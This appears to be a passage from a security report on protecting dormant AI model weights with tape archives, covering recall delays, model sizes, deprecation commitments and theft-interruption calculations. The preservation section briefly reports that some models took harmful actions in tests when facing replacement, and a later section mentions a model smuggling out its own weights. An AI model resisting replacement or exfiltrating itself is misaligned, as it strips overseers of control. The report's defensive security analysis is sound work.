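None of these studies measured how long a multi-terabyte file takes to arrive in full from a busy archive, which is the delay that matters most for weights. NCAR limited files to 200 MB, and the size groups in ECMWF's user archive ended at 32 GB. ECMWF's weather database now contains files of several terabytes, but Brinette and Fattibene (2026), in *ECMWF Site Report*, say that it recalls only the parts a user has asked for, never a whole file. The 83-minute estimate therefore depends on drive specifications and on IBM's test with 200 GB. It is probably about right for an idle library, since tape drives are best at reading long files from start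 to finish, but any figure for the delay a real queue would add is a guess.

### Cloud archive tiers

Amazon and Microsoft advertise much longer waits for their cheap cloud archives. Customers must request their data from these archives before they can read it.

| Service | Fastest option | Standard option | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Glacier Flexible Retrieval | 1–5 minutes, except for the largest objects | 3–5 hours | 5–12 hours |
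| Amazon Glacier Deep Archive | None | Within 12 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Microsoft Azure Archive | Possibly under an hour, for objects below 10 GB | Up to 15 hours | None |

These times are terms of service that customers can plan around, but a retrieval can finish sooner. Amazon's one-to-five-minute option is meant for objects under about 250 MB, so a model stored as one 2 TB object would be too large for the fast option at either company.

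A robot doesn't need 12 hours to fetch a cartridge, so these waits must come mostly from how the companies schedule requests and what they charge. Amazon sells an archive tier, Glacier Instant Retrieval, that returns data in milliseconds. For a developer, the practical difference is that the cloud company controls the wait. It can shorten the wait to please other customers, and a developer who had counted on 12 hours couldn't stop it.

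### Why operators shorten the delay

Archive operators treat delay as a fault and spend money to reduce it. Scientists can't work while they wait for data, and every unnecessary mount ties up a drive and wears the tape. Brinette and Fattibene reported that some of ECMWF's newest cartridges, the 50 TB type for the TS1170, had reached the end of their rated life after a few hundred mounts and less than three months of use.

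One remedy is to read files in a better order. Moore says IBM's most advanced drives can work out the quickest route between files and cut the winding between them by 40% to 60%. IBM advertises an improvement of up to 86% in random access time for the LTO-10 drive, presumably under favourable conditions. These gains matter a great deal to an archive of small files, but they don't speed up the retrieval of one large model stored as a single file, because there is no order to improve.

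Archives can also shorten delays by keeping popular data on disk. At ECMWF, a disk cache served 86.7% of requests to the user archive but only 45.9% of the bytes, which suggests that large files had to be read from tape more often. A retired model would rarely be in such a cache unless somebody had recalled it recently.

Operators can also change how the library handles cartridges. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *ECMWF Traces* reports that better management could cut the time to load a tape by a factor of 2.1 and the number of loads by a factor of 2.5, compared with standard settings. Part of the problem was that libraries put cartridges away too soon. In the weather database's logs, 14.8% of the loaded tapes had left another drive less than a minute earlier.

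Operators also buy more drives. ECMWF now has 772 drives for its primary copies, which take up just over an exabyte (a million terabytes) on 45,420 tapes. It reads 200 TB from the archive on an average day, and its paper *The living archive* reports more than 20,000 tape mounts a day. A 2 TB model would be 1% of a day's reading. The centre added further libraries in 2025 (Denvil, 2025, *Load balancing accesses to tape libraries*).

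Ordinary maintenance can also lengthen the delay. At the Jülich research centre in Germany, renaming a large number of files could make the backup software fetch them all from tape again, in no useful order. This took a long time once a thousand or more files were involved, according to Graf (2023) in the mailing-list thread *mmbackup vs SOBAR*. Anyone else who needed the same tape drives would presumably have had to wait.

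Operators of working archives spend their budget on reducing the delay, and what remains changes when they buy drives, when users go on holiday or when somebody renames a folder. A developer who relies on the delay for security would need to set a minimum in software, for example by making the robot wait two hours after each request is approved, which is longer than the entire recall of a 2 TB model.

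### How users respond to slow recalls

Slow retrieval could also make weights less safe if it encourages staff to keep copies outside the tape archive. A researcher who has waited an hour and a half for a retired model has a good reason to keep the retrieved copy.

Tiered storage frustrates users partly because the wait surprises them. Haustein points out that a migrated file looks like any other, so users expect it to open at once. According to IBM, the program that opens the file gets no notice that the recall may take a while. A file browser shows only a clock symbol until the file arrives.

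Some archives give users an approved way to avoid the wait. At Jefferson Lab, an American nuclear physics laboratory, the software can delete an old file from disk once it is on tape, but users can mark a file as in use to keep it on disk. This is sensible for physics data, but for weights it would let one person keep a dormant model online indefinitely, and the mark would look like normal use. A developer would have to limit who can set the mark and how long it lasts.

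Users also find unapproved ways to keep files on disk. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) deletes files from its temporary disk space if nobody has accessed them for ten days. Its *Scratch File System Purge Policy* prohibits users from changing access times, by any method, to make files look recently used and avoid deletion. TACC probably wrote this rule because somebody had done this, although the rule doesn't show how common the trick was. The same trick should work against the 30-day migration rule that Haustein and Müller-Wicke use as an example, since that rule also depends on when a file was last accessed.

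Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, deleted files after 30 days without activity. *Implementing a Hierarchical Storage Management system*, by Bode, Butler and colleagues, describes how research teams had to copy their data by hand to other file systems, to tape or to external sites, and copy it back when they needed it. The centre wanted automatic migration to tape partly to spare them this work, and the change was supposed to reduce the number of stray copies. Users would still have to wait for files, so Bode and colleagues recommended fetching the necessary ones before a computing job starts.

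The Texas and Illinois examples are weak evidence about tape delays, because those users were trying to avoid losing their files. People will go to more trouble to save their data than to avoid an hour's wait.

ECMWF's weather archive is a closer comparison. Its older forecasts are on tape, and users need authorised access and carefully planned requests to retrieve them. Source Cooperative's *ecmwf ifs grib*, a public collection of weather data, uses a tool that retrieves these forecasts and stores them as ordinary files elsewhere. Later users can read the copies without using ECMWF's tapes or request system. ECMWF also puts part of its data in cloud storage for similar convenience. Such copying is harmless for weather forecasts, which people want to share. If staff copied model weights this way, the log would record the first retrieval but no later use of the copies.

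Some evidence suggests that people don't always keep copies of the files they retrieve. When ECMWF's users fetched files from the user archive, 11% of their requests were for a file they had already retrieved in the same session. They evidently hadn't kept a copy or found it easier to ask again, perhaps because the disk cache usually made the second request quick. Repeat recalls from tape seem to be less common. CERN's *ATLAS 2018 tape recalls analysis* (2019) covers data from ATLAS, one of the laboratory's large particle detectors. About 5% of the files that users read from tape in 2018 in one storage class, and 14% in another, were recalled more than once. The other files may have stayed on disk for as long as anyone needed them, or nobody may have wanted them again.

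How often someone needs a model probably matters more than the exact length of the wait. An 83-minute recall twice a year is a minor nuisance, but the same recall every Monday would give a research team a strong reason to keep the model on disk. The archive studies don't measure how many users made private copies because recalls were slow, and staff at an AI company work under different rules from visiting scientists. A developer could find out how often its own staff keep such copies by searching its disks for models that are supposed to be only on tape.

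## How model weights differ from archived data

Tape libraries mostly hold scientific data and company records, and only some of what their operators have learned applies to model weights. A frontier model is tiny by archive standards, and the most valuable models are in constant use on many machines at once. A thief can also use a simplified copy that no archive would accept as a faithful record. Newer models soon overtake an old one, which makes it less worth stealing, but some dormant weights stay dangerous much longer than others.

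### A frontier model on one cartridge

The leading American companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so the most useful guide is the largest models whose weights anyone can download. One is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights.

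The size of the file depends on how many bits each parameter takes up. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, each parameter needs two bytes and the whole model takes up 5.6 TB. Reducing the precision to 4 bits shrinks the model to about 1.4 TB, according to the Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Moonshot published the earlier Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters, at 4-bit precision. The software developer Willison (2026) gave its size as 1.56 TB. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running an Alibaba model with the open-source program vLLM, lists versions at several precisions. A 40 TB LTO-10 cartridge can hold many copies of any of these.

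| Model and precision | Size | Whole copies on one 40 TB cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16-bit | 5.6 TB | 7 |
| Qwen3.8, 16-bit | 4.9 TB | 8 |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit | 2.5 TB | 16 |
| Kimi K3, mostly 4-bit | 1.56 TB | 25 |
| Qwen3.8, mostly 4-bit | 1.45 TB | 27 |

A closed model's 16-bit weights would need a second cartridge only if the model had more than 20 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

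The weather archive at ECMWF, by contrast, fills tens of thousands of tapes. Copying all of it would keep every drive there busy for more than five weeks, and users would soon notice that they couldn't get their forecasts. The whole archive is therefore very hard to steal unnoticed, even with an administrator's password, and model weights lack this protection.

Valuable files are also harder to find in a large archive. A spy may have to search a company's archive for the few documents worth taking, whereas a model's weights are in one file or folder, probably labeled with the model's name.

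RAND expected models to grow substantially, which would have made theft easier to spot. Models of published size haven't grown enough to help much yet. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4 already took up terabytes, and the largest open models are still under 10 terabytes, partly because developers now publish them at lower precision.

Space on tape is cheap, so a developer could put a whole series of retired models on one cartridge, and anyone who got hold of it would have them all. Giving each model its own cartridge reduces this risk but leaves most of the tape blank. The extra cost seems small for a company that spent many millions on training.

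Old checkpoints can be larger than finished weights because they may also include the optimiser state, a set of running statistics that guide each adjustment of the weights, which a developer needs to resume training. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, puts one 16-bit copy of the weights at about 5.56 TB and the data that the training system manages at tens of terabytes, though some of that data is temporary and wouldn't be in a checkpoint. The extra size provides little protection, because a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimiser state. It slows retrieval only if the developer has stored the weights and the optimiser state in the same files.

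### Live copies

Tape suits most archived files because people seldom read them. While a model is in use, however, the machines running it read its weights from memory for every word they produce.

Popular models also need many copies. The cloud company Lambda describes a set-up in which one running copy of Kimi K3 fills 16 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, across two machines. At that rate, 16,000 GPUs would hold 1,000 copies in memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3* describes another set-up, in which one group of eight GPUs processes prompts and a second group generates the answers, with the model loaded on both. An operator who expects more traffic adds more groups, each with its own copy.

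A copy of the model in memory is awkward to steal because its parts are spread over at least eight chips. The files that the machines load the model from are a better target. Lambda's set-up needs about 1.9 TB of shared storage for these files, and every machine in the group can read them.

Those files can't go to tape because the machines need them every time they start. vLLM reports that loading the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 from shared storage took 545 seconds at first and 306 seconds after a change of settings. The faster load ran at about 4.7 GB per second, nearly twelve times the speed of an LTO-10 drive. An operator who has worked to cut a nine-minute start to five won't accept a wait for tape whenever a machine fails.

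### Which weights could go to tape

The division between live and dormant weights depends on what people are doing with them, so a model can change category overnight.

| Weights | Live or dormant | Suitable for tape? | What the developer would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the memory of serving machines | Live | No | Nothing |
| The files those machines load | Live | No | Nothing |
| Models in training or under study | Live until the work ends | Only afterwards | Nothing until then |
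| Recovery copies of a current model | Dormant | Yes, if the company can wait for them after a failure | Fewer easy targets, but the same weights stay live elsewhere |
| Old checkpoints | Dormant | Yes | Protection for weights that may be close to a current model |
| Retired models | Dormant once nobody serves them | Yes | Protection for weights whose value is falling |
| Unreleased variants | Often under study at first | Yes, once the work ends | Potentially the most, as there may be no live copy and no public equivalent |

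Recovery copies gain the least protection from tape, even though companies already put backups on it, because the same weights stay live elsewhere. Moving recovery copies to tape also lengthens an outage if the company loses its faster copies.

Retired models are more promising candidates for tape storage, though companies use the word "retired" loosely. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers it to all paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February but make no immediate change for developers who use it in their own products. It had already withdrawn the model once and restored it after some paying users asked for more time. A rule that sent every model to tape on its official retirement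 date would have cut off customers in both cases.

A developer could instead wait until the last service has stopped using a model. That usually leaves plenty of time to prepare, since OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

Unreleased models have become more important in the past few months. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called Astra 6.1 because internal testing found it fell short of safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing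 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Neither decision alone makes the weights dormant. Researchers may want to study a failed model to find out what went wrong, and a company that has paused releases can still use its newest models in-house. Once that work stops, an unreleased model suits tape better than almost anything else a developer owns, because no customers depend on it and a thief may be unable to get anything comparable elsewhere.

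### Promises to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model in significant internal use from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights differed from those of an ordinary archive. Some users prefer older models, and researchers can still learn from them. Its most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Another reason was safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A model that expects the company to keep its weights may have less cause to resist retirement.

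Anthropic called preservation a small, low-cost first step. Keeping models available to the public is more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served, so most retired models will probably end up in storage. Anthropic has kept Opus 3 available, but has since said it isn't committing to do the same for every model.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that Anthropic was due to retire Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in mid-June 2026, which would add to the collection. The article describes the preserved models as being in "cold storage", but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether they are on tape or disk, how many copies the company will keep, or who may retrieve them.

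Anthropic's promise to keep model weights means it can't protect the weights it covers by deleting them. The promise covers models that the company uses heavily but never releases, including any it considers too dangerous to release. It doesn't cover checkpoints and variants that were little used, so Anthropic can still delete those. If no one has a use for them, deleting them prevents theft better than any storage system.

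Keeping the weights also isn't enough to bring a model back. When Kimi K3 came out, users needed a special build of vLLM to run it, and a developer that stores a model for twenty years has to store working software with it. The only sure way to check that the model and software still work together is to recall the model and run it. Each test puts a staged copy on disk, so frequent testing exposes the weights more often. Running the tests on an isolated machine would limit the risk.

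### Rough copies

An archive has to return every bit as its users stored it. A developer that preserves a model wants the same, since a researcher comparing it with later models needs the original. A thief who only wants a capable model can use an approximate copy.

Ordinary users of open models often accept an inexact or incomplete copy. The chipmaker NVIDIA made a version of Qwen3.8 that stores most of its numbers at 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file about 2.5 times smaller. NVIDIA ran both versions on six tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the smaller version scored 40.55 against 41.43 for the original. On each of the other five tests it scored the same or slightly higher, presumably by chance. Some users go further and remove parts of the model. vLLM's guide lists a version from the software company Red Hat that leaves out some of the sub-networks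 and takes up only about 1.1 TB, though the guide gives no test scores for it.

People made these compressed versions to run models on fewer chips, so the files had to stay practical for everyday use. Compression designed for theft can shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality.

A tape library slows even a thief who plans to compress the weights, because the thief must read them from tape first. Compression shortens the transfer out of the building but not the retrieval from tape.

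A developer can therefore delay a thief longer by keeping only the 16-bit version of a dormant model and deleting the smaller ones. One drive takes nearly four hours to copy the 5.6 TB 16-bit version, but only about an hour to copy the 1.4 TB 4-bit version. If a 4-bit version is also in the library, or still on the disks of machines that used to serve the model, a thief will take that one instead. Copies left on those disks may be the easiest to overlook.

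### How fast stolen weights lose their value

Scientific data can stay valuable for a very long time. Nobody can measure the weather of 1979 again, and old measurements may become more useful as the record grows. A model's value to a thief, by contrast, falls quickly, because a free model will soon do the same work.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, judging by the length of the tasks they can complete, and cited an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 after 22 months on the market. If the lag stays close to these estimates, a model stolen after that long in service would be weaker than open models that anyone can download for free.

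RAND considered it pointless to secure particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. The same reasoning applies less strongly to a secret model that public ones have overtaken. Stealing it may still embarrass the developer or reveal something about its methods, but it adds little to what the thief can do.

The lag differs greatly between skills, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares the model of that name with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 against 84.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8, with 43.5 against 49.8.

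Its successor shows the same unevenness. According to 问舟, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but it came thirteenth overall in Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. A developer deciding whether an old model is still worth protecting should therefore compare it with public models on the skills that would do harm, such as breaking into computers, because general averages could badly overstate or understate those skills.

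Some dormant weights also keep their value because a newer model was trained from them. 问舟 reports that Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 much further. Moonshot had already published Kimi K3, so nobody needed to steal it. But if a closed developer works the same way and keeps the starting model on a neglected disk, a thief who takes it gets the most expensive part of the current model's training and can try to do the rest. An old checkpoint like this should count as valuable until the models built on it are obsolete too.

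Variants without safeguards are a harder case. A developer may keep a version from before safety training, or one that follows any instruction, for research. A thief who steals such a version doesn't have to remove the safeguards, and it will answer a dangerous request just as readily in ten years. Its theft would add little danger if people can already strip the safeguards from an equally capable public model, but the stolen variant could stay unusual for years if developers of public models have kept the most hazardous knowledge out of them.

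### The cost of losing the only copy

Each extra copy of the data reduces the risk of loss but gives thieves another target. Archive operators usually worry more about loss. A developer that kept a retired model on a single cartridge in a vault would be very well protected against theft, but could lose the model if the cartridge failed.

The loss of the weights would be permanent. Repeating the training could cost tens of millions of dollars or more and would produce a similar model with different weights. For Anthropic, the loss would also break a public promise.

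For an ordinary retired model, loss is probably a bigger worry than theft. Public models will have caught up with it in most respects, so a theft would do limited harm, and the developer can reasonably keep two or three exact copies in different places. Tape suits this mainly because it is cheap and the copies sit idle. If the developer encrypts the tapes, it has to look after the keys just as carefully, since the model can't be recovered if every copy of the key is lost.

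The balance is different for a model that the developer withheld because it was dangerous. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, forcing Anthropic to shut it down quickly. Keeping its weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could smuggle them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case.

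Deletion would also prevent researchers from studying how the model became dangerous, and other models might learn that the company makes exceptions to its promises. The second concern is speculative, whereas the theft of a model with no public equal and a strong ability to help develop biological weapons would be a disaster. If the danger is that severe and nobody has a definite plan to study the model, the essay's case for deletion is stronger than the case against it.

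For less extreme cases, a developer could keep two encrypted copies offline and set a date to reconsider. The risk from theft is greatest in the first months, before public models catch up, but that is also when researchers are most likely to want the model back on disk.

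## When delay and reduced exposure stop a thief

Recalling a 2 TB model from tape takes 83 minutes, and this delay protects the weights only if the developer can respond in that time. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a method for estimating the chance of responding in time.

### Delay helps only after detection

Much of the theory comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) divides a security system's work into detection, delay and response. Sensors detect the intruder, walls and locks slow the intruder down, and guards arrive before the attack is complete. Delay before detection is "of no value" because nobody is responding yet. A wall that takes six hours to drill through gives the guards no extra time if the first alarm sounds when the drill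 breaks through.

The manual also requires a person to check an alarm and judge it genuine before it counts as detection. An automatic alert that sits in an inbox overnight doesn't meet that standard.

The alarm must also come early enough. Sandia's engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last point on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. If reviewers need 30 minutes to cancel an 83-minute recall, the alert has to reach them within the first 53 minutes. A notice at the end of the recall, which one user of IBM's software asked for, would come too late unless the thief needed another half-hour to move the weights out of the building.

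*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) shows three ways a system can fail: late detection, insufficient delay and slow response. Tape helps only by adding delay, so the developer has to arrange prompt alerts and a quick response separately.

### Calculating the chance of interruption

Sandia turned this principle into a model called EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a version for a programmable hand-held calculator. The model also appears in *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. It breaks an attack into steps and adds up the chances of stopping it:

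chance of interruption = sum over all steps of (chance of first detection at that step × chance that the remaining delay exceeds the response time)

In symbols, this is P(I) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pᵢ₋₁) × P(Tᵢ > R). pᵢ is the chance that an alarm at step i goes off and reaches the guards, Tᵢ is the time the intruder still needs at that point, and R is the time the guards need. The product of the (1 − p) terms is the chance that every earlier alarm failed.

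*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) gives an example in which an intruder crosses a fence and a yard, breaks through two locked doors and destroys a vital component. The guards need four minutes to respond. A camera in the yard has a 27% chance of alerting them with 7.6 minutes left, which is almost always enough. If the camera fails, the alarm on the outer door will probably work, but only 3.6 minutes remain by then, and the guards arrive in time about 13% of the time. The alarm on the inner door leaves them six seconds. Overall, the guards have a 35% chance of stopping the intruder.

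If the guards respond in three minutes instead of four, the chance rises to about 88%, because they can usually act on the outer door's alarm. Slowing the intruder by about two minutes in the hallway between the doors works equally well, because that delay comes after the outer door's alarm and the guards can use all of it.

*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia National Laboratories training exercise, gives a similar result for an attack on a plutonium store. If guards respond in 90 seconds, they have an 88% chance of interrupting the attack. Two more minutes of delay at the plutonium raise that to 99%, and adding a fence sensor then makes no visible difference. Tape delay is similarly well placed because it comes at the very end of the path to the weights, after a request that can trigger an alert.

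### An 83-minute recall

Suppose each request for a 2 TB model alerts reviewers outside the storage team, who can cancel the recall. Suppose also that they recognise a theft nine times out of ten. Their response times will vary, and Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, cite Sandia tests in which the standard deviation for guards was about 30% of the average. With that figure, and Sasser's approximation for the race between delay and response, the formula gives these results:

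| Average response | Time the thief must wait | Chance of stopping the recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 83 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 83 minutes | 81% |
| 3 hours | 83 minutes | 4% |
| Never | 83 minutes | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 21 minutes, with four drives reading in parallel | 14% |
| 3 hours | 203 minutes, with a two-hour hold in software | 61% |

The 90% is an assumption, and every figure would fall in proportion if the team recognized fewer thefts. The relative drop between one hour and three hours would stay the same. Reviewers stop most thefts if they usually respond within the recall time, and almost none if they usually take longer.

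Reading the model on four drives turns a good defence into a poor one, even though the reviewers work just as fast. A software hold has the opposite effect, and an eight-hour hold would bring the three-hour team back to 90%.

An average can also hide the hours when nobody is on duty. A team that works 40 hours a week covers only 24% of the week, and a thief who knows this will send the request on a Friday evening. The team then has no chance of stopping that recall, however likely it is to stop one during working hours.

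The developer can avoid this problem by making the robot wait for approval. If nobody answers, the recall never starts, so a slow review inconveniences researchers without helping thieves. The proposal's two-person approval works this way. Tape's 83-minute delay then matters only as a second chance to stop a theft if the approvers made a mistake or somebody forged their consent.

US rules for classified material use the same reasoning about time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable states, gives the alarm response times for secure government facilities. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if sensitive material is accessible outside containers and 15 minutes if it is in approved containers, because a thief needs extra time to open a container.

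The federal regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage*, differs slightly in that it allows 15 minutes for top-secret material in the open if other layers of security surround the area, and requires 5 minutes only if they don't. The limit for information at the lower "secret" level is 30 minutes. ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, a specification from the US intelligence director's office, explains that the outer layers make guards more likely to detect an intruder before entry. In EASI's terms, an earlier alarm leaves more time to respond.

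An 83-minute recall is longer than any of these limits, so a developer that met the loosest of them around the clock would have 53 minutes to spare. In some cases the regulation also accepts inspections instead of alarms, every two hours for top-secret containers and every four for secret ones. Periodic inspections would be a poor substitute for an alert on recalls. Someone who checked the recall queue every two hours would find an 83-minute recall in progress about 69% of the time, and someone who checked every four hours would find it about 35% of the time. A thief who knew the timetable could start just after one check and finish before the next.

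These calculations cover only one path to the weights, and a capable thief will look for an easier one. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of a costly vault door in a wall that hand tools can break through in seconds. In a tape archive, the easier path could be a direct command to the robot, a duplicate cartridge or a forgotten copy on disk.

### Why rare recalls are easier to check

The best argument for the proposal is that people seldom need dormant weights, so a reviewer can look into every request. If staff retrieve a retired model four times a year, the reviewer can phone each requester on a known number and find out what the model is for. The weather archive at ECMWF loads more than 20,000 tapes a day, far too many to check this way.

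The difference also affects how seriously a reviewer takes each alert. Suppose a thief tries once in ten years. In an archive with four legitimate recalls a year, one request in 41 would be the thief's. At ECMWF's volume, it would be one tape load in 73 million, and any alarm that caught it would almost certainly also go off for a great many legitimate loads.

False alarms weaken detection even when the sensors work. According to training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another American nuclear laboratory, frequent nuisance alarms make guards more likely to misjudge an alarm, and a long delay in assessing it lowers the chance of detection. US secure facilities therefore limit false alarms to one every 30 days in each alarm zone, according to KL Security's *SCIF Container Series*. Four recalls a year would be well within that limit, even if all four were false alarms.

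This advantage comes mostly from the weights being dormant. A locked disk folder that four people open each year would also produce few requests. Tape helps somewhat if the developer has turned off transparent recall, because requests are then more likely to come from somebody who wants the weights.

The rarity of requests also has a drawback, since a reviewer who has approved 40 honest ones over ten years may approve the next without thinking. The developer could test this by having a colleague submit an unexplained request and timing the response. Duggan and Scharmer's *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat* recommends small tests of this kind at nuclear sites, because procedures that depend on people are hard to test statistically.

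### How much a short exposure helps

Tape also reduces the time a readable copy spends on disk. If staff recall a model four times a year and each staged copy lasts three days, the weights are exposed for 12 days a year, or about 3% of the time. A model that stays on disk is exposed all year, so tape appears to remove about 97% of the risk.

That figure is right for a thief who breaks in at one random moment, takes whatever is readable and leaves. Many intruders stay much longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continued access to network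 equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

An intruder who can read the staged copy needs access during only one recall. If recalls come at random times, averaging four a year, and each copy stays staged for three days, the chance that an intrusion lasting d days overlaps with at least one copy is 1 − e^(−4(d + 3)/365).

| Time in the network | Chance of finding a staged copy |
|---|---|
| A single moment | 3% |
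| 14 days | 17% |
| 122 days | 75% |
| 400 days | 99% |

With recalls at exact three-month intervals, an intruder who stayed for 122 days would be certain to find one.

Deleting the staged copy sooner barely helps against a patient intruder. If each copy lasted three hours instead of three days, the weights would be exposed for only 0.14% of the year, but the 122-day intruder would still have a 74% chance of being present while a copy was staged. Three hours might be too short to move the whole model out, especially with an outbound limit, but an intruder who has waited for months can prepare to compress it.

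The real chances may be worse, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that someone eventually found. Victims were the first to notice in only 52% of all investigations. Mandiant (2026) attributes the recent rise in the overall median time to detection, from 11 days to 14, largely to intruders who hide in network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring.

Long intrusions also outlast short-lived logs. Kutscher warns that companies often keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how a 400-day intrusion began. With quarterly recalls and 90-day logs, each recall's record would expire at about the time of the next recall.

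None of this applies to an intruder who can request a recall, because that person can expose the weights on any day. The 3% figure is then irrelevant, and only the approval and the response to the alert matter.

The developer could further reduce the risk of theft by recalling weights only to an isolated machine, so that an intruder elsewhere in the network would not find them, however long the wait. The security team could also have someone watch all outgoing traffic during the 12 days a year when the weights are exposed. This is realistic for a retired model, whereas watching all year would be expensive.

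### Evidence from time-delay safes

Pharmacies have also used an enforced wait to protect something valuable. A time-delay safe has an electronic lock that makes staff wait before they can open it. The American chain CVS keeps controlled drugs in these safes, and nobody can override the delay, according to CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* (2019).

Reported robberies fell sharply wherever pharmacies installed time-delay safes. The Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) gives figures for two American chains, the regulator Alberta College of Pharmacy (2023) for western Canada, and Blue Line's *Time delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* (2024) for Toronto.

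| Pharmacies | Change in robberies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Walgreens, 1,400 stores, from 2009 | Rate down 76% | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| CVS, Indianapolis, from 2015 | Down 70% | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| CVS, 20 more states | Down 50% | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| British Columbia, after a 2015 requirement | Down 94% | Alberta College of Pharmacy |
| Calgary | 89 in 2021, 58 in 2022, 3 by 26 September 2023 | Alberta College of Pharmacy |
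| Toronto | 10 so far in 2024, against 60 by the same point in 2023 | Blue Line |

These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and most come from organisations that introduced or promoted the safes. Regulators also tend to act when robberies are unusually high, so some decline was likely anyway. In Toronto, the drop began in 2023, before all of Ontario's pharmacies had reported using the safes. But falls of 50% to 94% in so many places are hard to attribute to chance, and the safes probably account for much of the decline.

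Delay and reduced exposure seem to work mainly by deterrence. A detective told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that a robber who knows about the wait will probably not attempt the robbery. However, Purvis (2013) reports in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* that Garcia thinks deterrence has little value in protecting an asset. Whitehead and colleagues accept that delay may deter some attackers but leave this out of their analysis because it is so hard to measure, though the pharmacy figures provide a rough measurement.

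The evidence from pharmacies may not apply to every thief of model weights. Pharmacy staff notice a robber immediately, and every minute in the shop raises the robber's risk of arrest. An employee who requests a model under their own name faces a similar risk. Hackers in another country can wait 83 minutes at home with little risk, so a delay of that length probably deters very few of them.

Staff can't shorten a safe's delay, even under threat, so a developer should likewise make sure that no storage administrator can remove a software hold alone. The delay also deters only thieves who know about it, which is a reason to tell employees about the alerts and reviews.

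### How the design fares against each adversary

Delay matters more for theft than for unauthorised use, because the developer can't take back a stolen copy. If somebody runs a retired model on the developer's own machines, a reviewer who notices the next morning can still shut it down and delete the staged copy. A thief also has to move the weights out of the network after the recall, which gives the developer another chance to detect and stop the theft.

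The design works best against an outside intruder who has stolen a researcher's password. The intruder's request triggers an alert, and the reviewer phones the researcher, who knows nothing about it. If reviewers respond within 30 minutes, they should stop most such thefts. Keeping the weights online only briefly also helps against intruders who leave within a few days. The same phone call would uncover an outsider who wanted to run the model in place, and that intruder would also need to take over a group of expensive chips without anyone noticing.

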